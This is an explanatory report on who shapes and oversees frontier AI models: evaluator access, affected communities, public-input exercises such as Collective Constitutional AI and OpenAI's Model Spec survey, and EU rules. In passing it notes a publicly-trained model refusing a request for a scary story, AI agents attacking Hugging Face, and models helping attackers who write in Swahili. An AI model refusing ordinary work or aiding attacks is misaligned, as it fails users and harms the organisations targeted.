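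Many of the signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from these terms, but their demands address problems that had already occurred, such as the late transcripts at OpenAI. METR proposed similar terms in October, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also said that evaluators studying unreleased models should ideally have roughly the same access to a company's code and infrastructure as an employee has.

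The signatories' most useful demand may be that evaluators can speak to a company's board promptly and without interference. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can seek to delay a release, but it depends on staff to tell it about faults. Embedded evaluators have no power to delay a release, but they may find those faults. If they could take the evidence straight to the committee, the directors would get it before the release and from someone who doesn't report to the chief executive. None of the reported agreements gives evaluators this right.

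### Can an evaluator stop a release?

Under the terms reported so far, an evaluator can't delay or veto a release at Anthropic or OpenAI. The strongest right any evaluator has is to publish, which METR can do at Anthropic, subject to redactions. SecureBio needs Anthropic to approve its text before publishing, and until then it can only advise.

Publication also tends to come late. METR published its review of Anthropic's February sabotage report a month later. Its two reviews of the August risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. If METR's staff found the Swahili fault three weeks before a release and spent four weeks agreeing redactions, customers would have the model before they could read about the fault. A deadline for redactions would solve part of this problem, as would a right to publish a short warning first.

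An evaluator could also end its contract publicly, much as Axon's advisers resigned over the Taser drone. If METR left Anthropic this way, it would embarrass a company that has advertised METR's access as evidence of its openness. But METR would lose that access, and its duty of confidentiality might still prevent it from explaining exactly why it left. No evaluator seems to have tried this with a major developer.

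## Are the people affected by AI systems represented?

Outside evaluators can find dangers that a company missed, but the people exposed to those dangers didn't choose the evaluators and can't replace them. Some affected communities have spoken to AI companies directly, while others have had to sue. No developer is known to have given any of the groups below a vote on releases or safety research.

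### Young people and their parents

Nearly 60 per cent of American teenagers use ChatGPT. In a survey by the research organisation RAND, nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and nearly two-thirds of those had told nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is safer for teens* (2026). Anthropic requires its users to be over 18. OpenAI admits younger users because it thinks practising with AI will better prepare them for adult life, according to Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens*.

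At first, OpenAI seems to have asked mainly adults what teenagers needed. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) cites conversations with "experts, advocacy groups and policymakers". Parents can link their accounts to their children's and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, though the child can disconnect the accounts. These controls give parents no power over how OpenAI designs the product.

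In October 2026, OpenAI agreed to support a Student Advisory Council for three years. Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?* (2026) reports that the students will comment on AI safety, parental controls and AI literacy. The council belongs to the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, which may make it easier for the students to criticise OpenAI than if they met at its offices. But OpenAI is also supporting the lab, and the lab's research director, David Bickham, already sits on the company's Expert Council. OpenAI isn't known to have promised to reply to the students' recommendations.

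Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that monitors media and technology for families, has had more influence from outside. It sponsored Adam's Law, a California law on crisis referrals, alerts to parents and age checks. OpenAI endorsed the law. The governor signed it in September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027.

The nonprofit's Youth AI Safety Institute then tested ChatGPT for Teens, a more restricted version that OpenAI had launched in August. Researchers posing as teenagers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. They discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen accounts, but the linked parents' accounts received only a handful of alerts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). ChatGPT did refuse sexual role play, but Mint reported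 that it failed to suggest professional help in more than a quarter of the relevant tests.

OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. This could explain the missing alerts, but not the missing referrals, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline without a parent's account. The institute urged OpenAI to stop marketing the product to minors until it was safer, but had no power to require this.

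### Families who went to court

Adam Raine's parents got OpenAI's attention by suing it for wrongful death in August 2025. In 2026, families of the victims of a school shooting in British Columbia sued, alleging that ChatGPT played a part in their children's injuries or deaths. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of minors, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). OpenAI has disputed families' claims that ChatGPT contributed to harm and says it has kept strengthening its safeguards.

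A company can't reach everyone with a stake in its AI systems by surveying its customers, as the British Columbia case shows. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT contributed to the children's injuries or deaths through someone else's use of it.

A court can order a company to hand over internal documents and pay damages, which no advisory council can do. But a family usually can't sue until it has been harmed. The Raines' loss helped produce a general rule, Adam's Law, which is named after their son, but the law will take effect nearly two years after they filed their lawsuit.

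Organisations that AI agents have attacked may also depend on the courts. But in the lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face, California decides what to ask for and whether to settle. Hugging Face might care more about compensation or a technical fix.

### People in mental distress

When AI companies seek advice on how to treat users in distress, they mostly ask people other than those users. OpenAI introduced the members of its Expert Council by their professional work, not by any personal experience of a crisis, though some may have had one. Anthropic asked Christian leaders, among others.

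There are decent reasons not to consult people during or soon after a suicidal crisis. They can't be expected to attend a product meeting, and an interview could make the crisis worse. But people who have recovered could describe which replies helped them and which made them close the app. A company could work with a clinic to find volunteers and support them afterwards.

### Anthropic and religious groups

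At the end of March 2026, Anthropic invited about 15 Christians from churches, universities and business to a two-day meeting. They discussed how its chatbot, Claude, should respond to grieving users and those at risk, and whether an AI could be a "child of God", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior*. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who attended, told the Washington Post that a year earlier she would not have thought Anthropic cared about religious ethics (Business Report, 2026).

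Religious advisers may have had more influence on Claude than most of the groups it affects. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that many religious and ethics leaders had helped with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. Outsiders can't tell which sentences came from them, and Anthropic decides what the final text says.

Anthropic also chose whom to invite. Luke Burgis, a writer, said he had declined "on principle" and that AI companies were already dividing Christians, according to Premier Christian News. His refusal shows that the 15 people who accepted can't speak for a whole religion, let alone for people of other faiths. One participant said Anthropic had described the meeting as the first in a series with different traditions, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude's Spiritual Development* (2026).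 Including more traditions would make the consultation fairer but its results harder to use, because religious communities "see priorities differently," as Rabbi Diana Gerson told The Philadelphia Inquirer after a roundtable between AI companies and faith groups.

### OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission

OpenAI consulted a much wider range of people in 2025, but about charity rather than the safety of its models. In April, it set up a commission to advise on the philanthropy of the nonprofit that controls the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were scrutinising OpenAI's restructuring at the time, so the company had a good reason to show it was listening to the public.

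The commission had five members:

- Dolores Huerta is a veteran labour and civil rights organiser.
- Monica Lozano is a former media executive who has led an education foundation.
- Jack Oliver is a political and financial adviser.
- Robert Ross ran the California Endowment, a health foundation, and later joined OpenAI's Expert Council.
- Daniel Zingale, who convened the group, had advised three governors of California.

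Newsday reported that they chose not to deal with Sam Altman at all, to protect their independence. They did speak to the company's senior researchers.

The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations over three months. It held seven listening sessions and asked for written submissions. It listed unions of farm workers and carpenters, arts groups, clinics, food banks and churches among the participants, along with a few organisations that work on AI safety.

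It also wrote that these organisations represented over 7 million Americans. That is very different from hearing from 7 million people, because a union official can speak to a commission without most of the union's members knowing. The list leans heavily towards California and includes the Dolores Huerta Foundation and the California Endowment, which had obvious ties to two of the commissioners.

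Participants raised problems that grants alone can't solve. James Francis complained, "Our stories are being scraped from us and sold back to us." Someone at a rural session asked whether companies could share the proceeds with the people whose data they mine. Hugo Morales of Radio Bilingüe hoped AI could help young people learn their native languages. Others said companies often consult communities after making a decision, and some distrusted the commission's own process for similar reasons.

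The commission made ten recommendations, mainly about philanthropy. It wanted an emergency fund for community organisations, more public education about AI, and long-term grants. It also asked the nonprofit to stay independent of commercial interests, accept continued oversight by the attorneys general, and document how public input changed its behaviour. On safety, it proposed funding independent research and paying civil society groups to test AI systems for dangers. It didn't propose a community vote on releases, which would have gone well beyond its assignment.

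The commission's recommendations did not bind OpenAI. In a statement published by OpenAI, its board thanked the commission for "valuable input" but didn't commit to any particular recommendation. The day after the report came out, the company announced a $50 million fund for community organisations (*A $50 million fund to build with communities*). The first round gave $40.5 million to 208 groups out of nearly 3,000 applicants, according to Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits*. In *Committing to communities* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation credited the commission with the idea and promised another $50 million.

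The fund is a real result, and groups can generally spend its grants as they choose. But it was also one of the easiest recommendations to accept, because the first $50 million was about one six-thousandth of OpenAI's $300 billion valuation at the time, and OpenAI gave up no control over its models. The 2026 round supports community services, the arts and local journalism. It excludes university research centres and think tanks, so an academic laboratory that wanted to test ChatGPT's safeguards couldn't apply.

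OpenAI's record on the commission's governance proposals is mixed. Its October 2025 agreements kept the attorneys general involved, as the commission had wanted, but the attorneys general had their own legal powers and presumably didn't need the commission's encouragement. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board then, which is hard to reconcile with the independence the commission had asked for.

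### Why companies seldom ask the public

Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 people for an hour each between September 2022 and January 2023 to learn how commercial AI labs involved the public. Nine worked at AI companies, from start-ups to large developers, and three were specialists in participation from outside industry. The researchers belonged to the Ada Lovelace Institute, which doesn't accept money from technology companies. They coded the transcripts for recurring ideas and grouped these into six themes.

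Interviewees could name many methods, including surveys, workshops and citizens' juries, but few had used them. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company about a product's design or ease of use. Those people were generally experts rather than members of the public. Two interviewees said companies often brought in experts in place of lay people. Two people's accounts are weak evidence about a whole industry, but the councils that OpenAI and Anthropic later created are consistent with them.

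The interviewees described five main obstacles:

- Participation costs a lot of time and money, and many staff lack the training to work with community groups. One interviewee wanted to do more of it but thought making language models truthful was a higher priority.
- Companies often don't make anybody responsible for it. Employees who take it on may get no reward, and may not know that another team has tried the same thing.
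- Staff worry about exploiting people. One described how a company might talk to a few Black people and then treat their approval as proof of fairness.
- Companies have little reason to publish what they did, because a rival could copy the method or the public could criticise it.
- A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that staff don't know whom to ask, and participants may not know what they are judging.

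One interviewee recalled being told, even on a well-funded project, to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. Groves and colleagues concluded that participation gave the public no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs.

The study is small and almost four years old. It finished about two months after ChatGPT's launch, so it predates every OpenAI and Anthropic consultation described above. The researchers sent 47 personal invitations, and some of those who accepted may have kept quiet about confidential projects. But the researchers mostly recruited people already interested in participation. If those people had little to report, their less interested colleagues probably had even less.

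### Newer evidence

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who build AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Most of the survey questions were about one particular system, which makes the answers more reliable than general statements of good intentions. The table gives the percentage of participants who thought their system affected each group and the percentage who had involved that group.

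| Group | System affects it | Developers involved it |
|---|---|---|
| The general public | 28% | 4% |
| People affected who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |

Developers were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it. They involved typical users far more often, at 58 per cent. Only 11 per cent said they involved outsiders to give affected people some agency, while 58 per cent wanted to understand stakeholders' needs.

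Timing also limited what outsiders could change. Developers mostly consulted them after the company had settled a product's purpose, asking them to try a prototype or test how easy the product was to use. None of the ten interviewees had chosen a system's objective together with the people it would affect. Eight saw possible conflicts between their company's commercial interests and what stakeholders might tell it. One had reported serious risks to a vulnerable group and said management cared only about the bad publicity.

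The survey is better evidence about ordinary software companies than about OpenAI or Anthropic. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and most of the sample was male and based in Britain. Its results still agree with the earlier interviews. Participants who involved stakeholders to meet legal requirements ranked that among their most important reasons. A law requiring companies to consult affected people before deciding what to build might therefore work better than additional voluntary guidance.

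*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* included activists and data workers among its 12 interviewees. The interviews let them share their views with researchers but did not provide a way to give input to a company.

### Who may speak for a community?

A company that wants to hear from an affected community can't invite everyone, so someone has to speak for the rest. Each way of choosing that person gives a different group control over the choice.

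| Spokesperson | Who chooses them | Can the community remove them? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Usually the company | No | A psychologist on OpenAI's Expert Council |
| Elected official | Voters | Yes, if its members can vote | An attorney general who sues |
| Union leader | Union members or their delegates | Yes | The head of a teachers' union |
| Advocacy group | Its founders, board and funders | No | Common Sense Media |
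| Person chosen by lot | Chance, from a list that somebody draws up | No, but the job is short | A member of a citizens' jury |

Elected officials have the best claim to make rules for everyone, and unlike other stakeholders, they can force a company to obey. But most teenagers and foreigners can't vote for them. If a Kenyan hospital loses its records because a model helped an attacker who wrote in Swahili, its patients and staff have no vote in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

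Union leaders answer to a narrower group that they know well. The American Federation of Teachers, which works with OpenAI and others on AI training and guidelines for schools, has insisted that teachers have a say in how the tools are built, according to the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission. Workers without a union have no comparable representative, and teachers' interests can differ from their pupils'.

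Advocacy groups have time to study a product and the freedom to embarrass its maker. However, parents didn't elect Common Sense Media, and its Youth AI Safety Institute receives some of its funding from industry. The institute also tested ChatGPT against the requirements of a law that Common Sense Media had sponsored, so it had an interest in showing that the law was needed. The results shouldn't be ignored, but these are reasons for somebody else to repeat the tests.

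Choosing participants by lottery stops a company from picking people it expects to agree with it. Google DeepMind and the Royal Society of Arts, a British charity, once used a citizens' jury to discuss decisions made by algorithms. However, a small random group can easily miss the people with the most at stake. If the RAND survey is right, a jury of 25 Americans aged 12 to 21 would include about five who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. But a jury of 25 drawn from all adults would almost certainly include no parent who had lost a child after such a conversation. Organisers can reserve seats for bereaved parents, but somebody has to decide who qualifies and how many seats to reserve.

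### Do experts protect people better than representatives?

There is a good case that experts can represent the people affected by AI systems. A lonely teenager may enjoy a chatbot that claims to have feelings, while a psychologist recognises how it could make the teenager dependent. OpenAI's Expert Council unanimously opposed erotic chats, but representatives elected by ChatGPT's adult users might have voted for them. Bereaved parents know one failure in detail, but not how often the same safeguard works. The tests of ChatGPT for Teens needed clinicians to assess the crisis advice, and they judged that much of it was sound but that many conversations still needed a referral.

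Experts are less reliable at predicting how people will behave. Alerts to parents work only if teenagers give their real age and link their accounts to a parent's. Semafor pointed out that they have little incentive to do either. Most of the young people in the RAND survey who had asked a chatbot about their mental health were keeping it secret. If they thought the chatbot would tell their parents, some might stop asking or switch to a less careful one. Teenagers could have warned a company about this before it designed the alerts.

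Some choices also depend more on values than on evidence. For example, OpenAI puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom when these principles conflict. A psychiatrist can estimate how many lives an alert might save, but has no special authority to decide how much privacy a 17-year-old should give up for it. If the company chooses the psychiatrist, the 17-year-old also has no way to object to that choice.

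Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same AI product, so neither side can show that its approach works better. The approaches can be combined. Two people interviewed by Groves and colleagues suggested copying the US approval process for medical devices, which they said requires companies to involve patients. Engineers and doctors still take part in that process. For a teenagers' chatbot, clinicians could set the minimum standard for replies in a crisis, and teenagers and parents could then choose among the designs that meet it.

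## Does asking the public change how a model behaves?

Several developers have asked samples of the public how a chatbot should behave. Only one such exercise seems to have properly tested the effect on a model's behavior, by training two models that differed only in whether the public or the company supplied the rules. Anthropic ran it in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI.

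At the time, Anthropic trained Claude to follow a constitution, a list of principles that its employees compiled from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that written principles give the public a direct way to influence a model and understand its rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) likewise describes a constitution as easier to debate than the more common training method, in which paid workers compare a model's answers and outsiders can't see why the workers prefer one answer to another.

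### How votes became principles

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults. The sample reflected the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but not race, which the company could not track.

Participants also had to say that they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, people were confused and wrote off-topic statements. The researchers assumed the filter would not distort the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of a product haven't both read about it and discussed it, so the sample probably left out many of the Americans who knew least about AI.

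The participants used Polis, a website where large groups vote on one another's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed on with Anthropic, and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that the chatbot could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity." The model had no way to report anything, though an AI agent with email access might be able to today.

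Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by clustering people who voted alike. In the raw data, the groups had 708 and 386 members. They disagreed on several questions, including whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and neither side's statement on that subject entered the constitution.

The researchers ranked the statements by how much both groups liked them and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They chose that number because they weren't sure the training would work with a much longer list. They then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The resulting public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

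About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. It also described what a model should do more often than what it should avoid.

### The consensus score

The researchers ranked statements by their "group-aware consensus", a score that Polis calculates in two steps. For each opinion group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement:

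(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies the groups' results together. The added 1 and 2 prevent a few votes from producing an extreme result. If only one member of a group has voted on a statement and that member agreed, the estimate is two-thirds instead of 100 per cent.

Suppose one group has 100 voters and the other has 50, and everyone votes on two statements, X and Y:

| Statement | Group of 100 | Group of 50 | Agreement overall | Score |
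|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 agree: 81/102 = 0.79 | 30 agree: 31/52 = 0.60 | 73% | 0.47 |
| Y | 95 agree: 96/102 = 0.94 | 10 agree: 11/52 = 0.21 | 70% | 0.20 |

The statements have almost equal support overall, but X scores more than twice as high as Y because most people in both groups accept X, while four-fifths of the smaller group don't support Y. A statement can even score lower than one with less overall support. If all 100 members of the larger group and 15 members of the smaller one agreed with Y, it would have 77 per cent support, more than X, but its score would be only about 0.30.

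Neither statement would have entered the public constitution, because the lowest score among the statements included was 0.723. With two groups, a statement needs roughly 85 per cent agreement in each to score that high. Participants agreed with one another so often that the median statement scored 0.70.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The score addresses this only in part, because it protects a minority only when its members vote alike and the software can recognise them as a group. If the minority is spread across both groups, making up a tenth of each, the other nine-tenths can still adopt a principle it strongly opposes. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds, since a statement with 85 per cent support in each of three groups would score only about 0.61.

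### Training and comparing the models

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on the company's own "Standard" constitution. During training, another model compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and chose the one that better matched a principle from the constitution. Those choices determined which answers the training rewarded. The two models had the same training data, settings and random seed, so any systematic difference between them should have come from the constitutions.

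The first versions of the chatbot were unusable. Anthropic's October 2023 post *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that one answered "hey" by apologising for its inappropriate and harmful previous responses. Anthropic fixed this by giving harmlessness less weight in training. No participant had voted on that weight, yet it seems to have affected how the chatbot greeted people more than any of the 75 principles did.

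The final models were equally capable, and people who used them noticed little difference:

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The two ratings come from people who chatted with two models at once and picked the better answer, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a 22-point lead means winning about 53 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues called the difference in harmlessness only just statistically significant.

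The clearest benefit was on a test of social bias, which measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when it doesn't have enough information to answer a question. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories. The reduction was especially large for physical appearance and for disability, the latter perhaps because of the public's principle on accessibility. Anthropic described the overall difference in bias as clear but small.

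On a test that compares a model's opinions with those in American surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues thought this was because the model more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which wouldn't answer a political survey the way they would.

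The researchers also wrote prompts designed to bring out differences between the models. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model said it had no view. When they asked for a very scary story about death, the Standard model wrote one, but the public model refused, presumably because one of its principles favoured the "least scary" response.

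A popular principle can also make a model less accurate. The public constitution favoured answers that showed "learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the model trained on it whether it could learn new things, its answer was that it was designed to learn continuously. The Standard model gave the correct answer, that its knowledge didn't change after training. The public constitution also required truthfulness, but participants had voted on each statement separately and never decided which should take priority when they conflicted.

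### How far to trust the result

The experiment is good evidence that rules from the public can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable, but weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether it followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how well such models follow individual principles. For example, the public constitution prohibited helping with unlawful acts, but a model trained on it might still help someone break into a network if they asked in Swahili.

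Anthropic admitted that it had probably made a mistake in training by using the same prompts for both models. Some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. A principle about disability, for example, can't have much effect if it rarely applies to the prompts. Prompts written for the public constitution might have produced larger differences between the models.

The researchers' 21 examples may also have influenced the outcome. Huang and colleagues thought this unlikely, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But nine of the 21 reappear in recognisable form among the final principles, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's own constitution. Participants might have suggested the same ideas anyway, because few people favour torture or aggressive chatbots. Even so, the overlap between the two constitutions is weaker evidence that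 the public independently agreed with Anthropic than it first appears.

Participants didn't see how a model would behave under the rules they were voting on, and they couldn't discuss the rules with one another. People who all support a "respectful" chatbot may disagree about whether it should correct a grieving user's mistake.

### Did the public's principles reach Claude?

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle to encourage respect for disability rights, and credited its research on Collective Constitutional AI. The public constitution's principle on disability combined three statements that participants had written, and none of the researchers' examples had mentioned the subject, so the public's influence on a commercial model is fairly easy to trace in this case.

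The other 74 principles aren't known to have entered Claude's constitution because of the vote, and Anthropic isn't known to have released the public model. Yet participants read on the voting site that the researchers would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", and that they would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. This came close to participation washing, although Anthropic published the data and described its own judgment calls in unusual detail.

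Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution in January 2026. Its main author was Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, according to VICE's *Claude’s Creator Wrote a Constitution for Claude* (2026). ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reported that outside experts in law, psychology, philosophy and other fields also helped. Anthropic isn't known to have held a public vote on it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz pointed out that the document does not explain who must approve changes.

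A long document that gives reasons may guide a model better than 75 short instructions, some of which mean very little (such as choosing the "most acceptable" response), but it is harder for a thousand people to write by voting.

### OpenAI's grants for democratic experiments

OpenAI paid others to design public input exercises before it ran a large one itself. In *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023), OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in how to decide what rules AI systems should follow. Each winning team had about three months to test its idea with at least 500 people and publish a report. OpenAI said the experiments were not binding, "at least for now".

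OpenAI listed questions the teams could use, and the teams could add their own. For example, OpenAI asked when a chatbot should give medical advice or emotional support, and how it should respond to questions about public figures' views.

Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries competed for the grants. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose the ten winners, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). One team designed voting tokens that let people show how strongly they felt about a statement. Another built a chatbot that asked people about difficult situations and summarised their values on cards for them to check.

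The teams found that people can agree on rules even about divisive subjects. In one project, Americans wrote guidelines for chatbots on topics including vaccines, and every guideline won more than 72 per cent support from Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But in each session, the same team also found a small group who thought it was wrong to stop a chatbot from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. Majority voting left them with rules they strongly opposed.

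Other findings make a single survey look less reliable. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor access to technology. A team in the Philippines struggled to transcribe discussions because speech recognition software worked badly in Tagalog and other local languages.

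OpenAI's grants produced methods and code that anyone could use, but the company did not report changing any ChatGPT rule as a result. It had told applicants that better methods mattered more than their specific answers. In January 2024, it announced a Collective Alignment team of researchers and engineers to build public input into its models.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared this document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, India and Kenya. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

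OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and showed participants four possible answers to each, instead of asking them to read the Model Spec. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings, and wrote criteria for a good answer. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. People could see what a rule would mean in practice, which avoided a weakness of Anthropic's exercise.

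An AI model then ranked the same answers using the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI chose the prompts behind the 80 per cent figure, and other prompts might have given a different result, so the figure doesn't mean that people approved of four-fifths of the Model Spec. OpenAI had also trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the written rules.

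OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, suggested new wording, and tested whether it brought the AI's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and an AI model checked them against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every response from a much larger group.

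OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally against its safety policy, planned product changes and practical limits. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It was less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it did not train and compare models as Anthropic had. The exercise changed OpenAI's rules, but OpenAI published no measurement of how much those changes affected ChatGPT.

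The proposals that OpenAI held back appear to have included political messages tailored to particular people and erotica for adults. OpenAI had decent reasons for caution. A person who ranks one persuasive political message highly isn't considering the effect of sending millions of them. OpenAI also acknowledged that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. Its Expert Council raised both risks, which the survey hadn't asked the public to consider, when it opposed adult mode five months later. OpenAI essentially told both the public and the council that it would make the decision itself.

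### DeepMind's focus groups and Meta's forums

Google DeepMind's STELA study, published in 2024, involved fewer people but used discussions. Unlike a vote, a discussion can reveal why an answer offends someone. Researchers showed examples of chatbot answers to people from four historically underrepresented groups in the United States, including African American and Latino participants, and drew up rules from their responses. DeepMind isn't known to have trained a model on the rules or adopted them for a product.

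In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Community Forum with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered a survey, read briefing materials, talked in small online groups, questioned experts and then answered the survey again. This let the organisers see how opinions changed after people had learned more.

Meta's forum asked people how chatbots should give advice and how much they should resemble humans. Majorities accepted chatbots that seemed human or used past conversations, as long as users knew. A second forum in 2024 asked people in other countries, including India and Nigeria, about AI agents. Meta said it would use the results to develop its products, but it isn't known to have published a list of the recommendations it accepted and rejected. Without that list, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the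 forums changed the company's plans or supported them.

### Exercises in 2026

In the largest exercise reported in 2026, Anthropic asked people what they wanted from AI rather than having them write rules. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) states that 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries took part. Many wanted more time for life outside work. Such answers may help Anthropic decide which products to build, but people who had lost a job to AI, or whose hospital an AI agent had attacked, could take part only if they also used Claude.

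OpenAI has said that collective alignment is one of the ways it is investing in public feedback on the Model Spec. It doesn't appear to have published a second round as large as the 2025 survey. No 2026 exercise is known to have turned a public vote into rules for a released model.

### Who controlled the exercises?

The companies kept the final decision in every case, but they gave up different amounts of control over the earlier steps.

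| Exercise | Question | Sample | Translation into rules | Final adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | The same two, through a survey company | The same two | Anthropic |
| Democratic Inputs grants | OpenAI's list, or the teams' own questions | The teams | The teams | OpenAI, with no duty to adopt anything |
| Collective alignment | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers and AI models | OpenAI's internal review |
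| STELA | DeepMind's researchers | DeepMind's researchers | DeepMind's researchers | No adoption known |
| Community Forums | Meta and Stanford | Meta and its partners | Left to Meta | Meta |

All five exercises fall at or near level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale of how much power a company transfers. The company decided when to ask, and it could interpret the answers as it liked.

Control over the translation matters because a company could discard a popular demand it dislikes while filtering out unusable submissions. Anthropic and its partner discarded about three-quarters of the submitted statements before selecting any principles, though most of those were probably duplicates or nonsense that had to be removed. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their data, so a critic can look for popular demands that were dropped. Publishing the reason for each rejected proposal would make the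 search much easier.

### Releases and research priorities

None of these exercises dealt with when a company should release a model or which safety research it should fund. OpenAI limited its grants to questions about model behaviour so that it could test a team's recommendations by comparing versions of a model. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their method didn't cover companies' organisational or governance decisions, and worried that it might distract people from them.

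It is easier to ask the public about a model's behaviour than about safety research or release decisions. Anyone can judge whether an answer is rude, but few people can judge whether a model's safeguards would stop a skilled attacker, and companies keep much of the evidence secret. Still, some of these questions depend more on values than on expertise. A representative sample of the public could say how long a company should delay a useful medical chatbot to fix a fault that affects only Swahili speakers, or how much of its computing power should go to safety.

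At least one of Anthropic's participants submitted a statement proposing to keep AI away from people with criminal records. That may be a bad idea, but deciding who may use a model is part of a release decision. The moderators removed the statement before it could enter the constitution.

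## What would give outsiders a binding say?

Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public how their models should behave but kept release decisions for themselves. A law could take some of that power away. Most of the laws on advanced models only require developers to describe what they do, though Illinois will also require them to hire outside auditors. Outsiders already have stronger rights in other fields, including a veto over medical experiments and seats on company boards.

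### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and the code also requires independent outside evaluations. A developer can skip these if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025.

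The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That is a real power over releases, but it belongs to a regulator.

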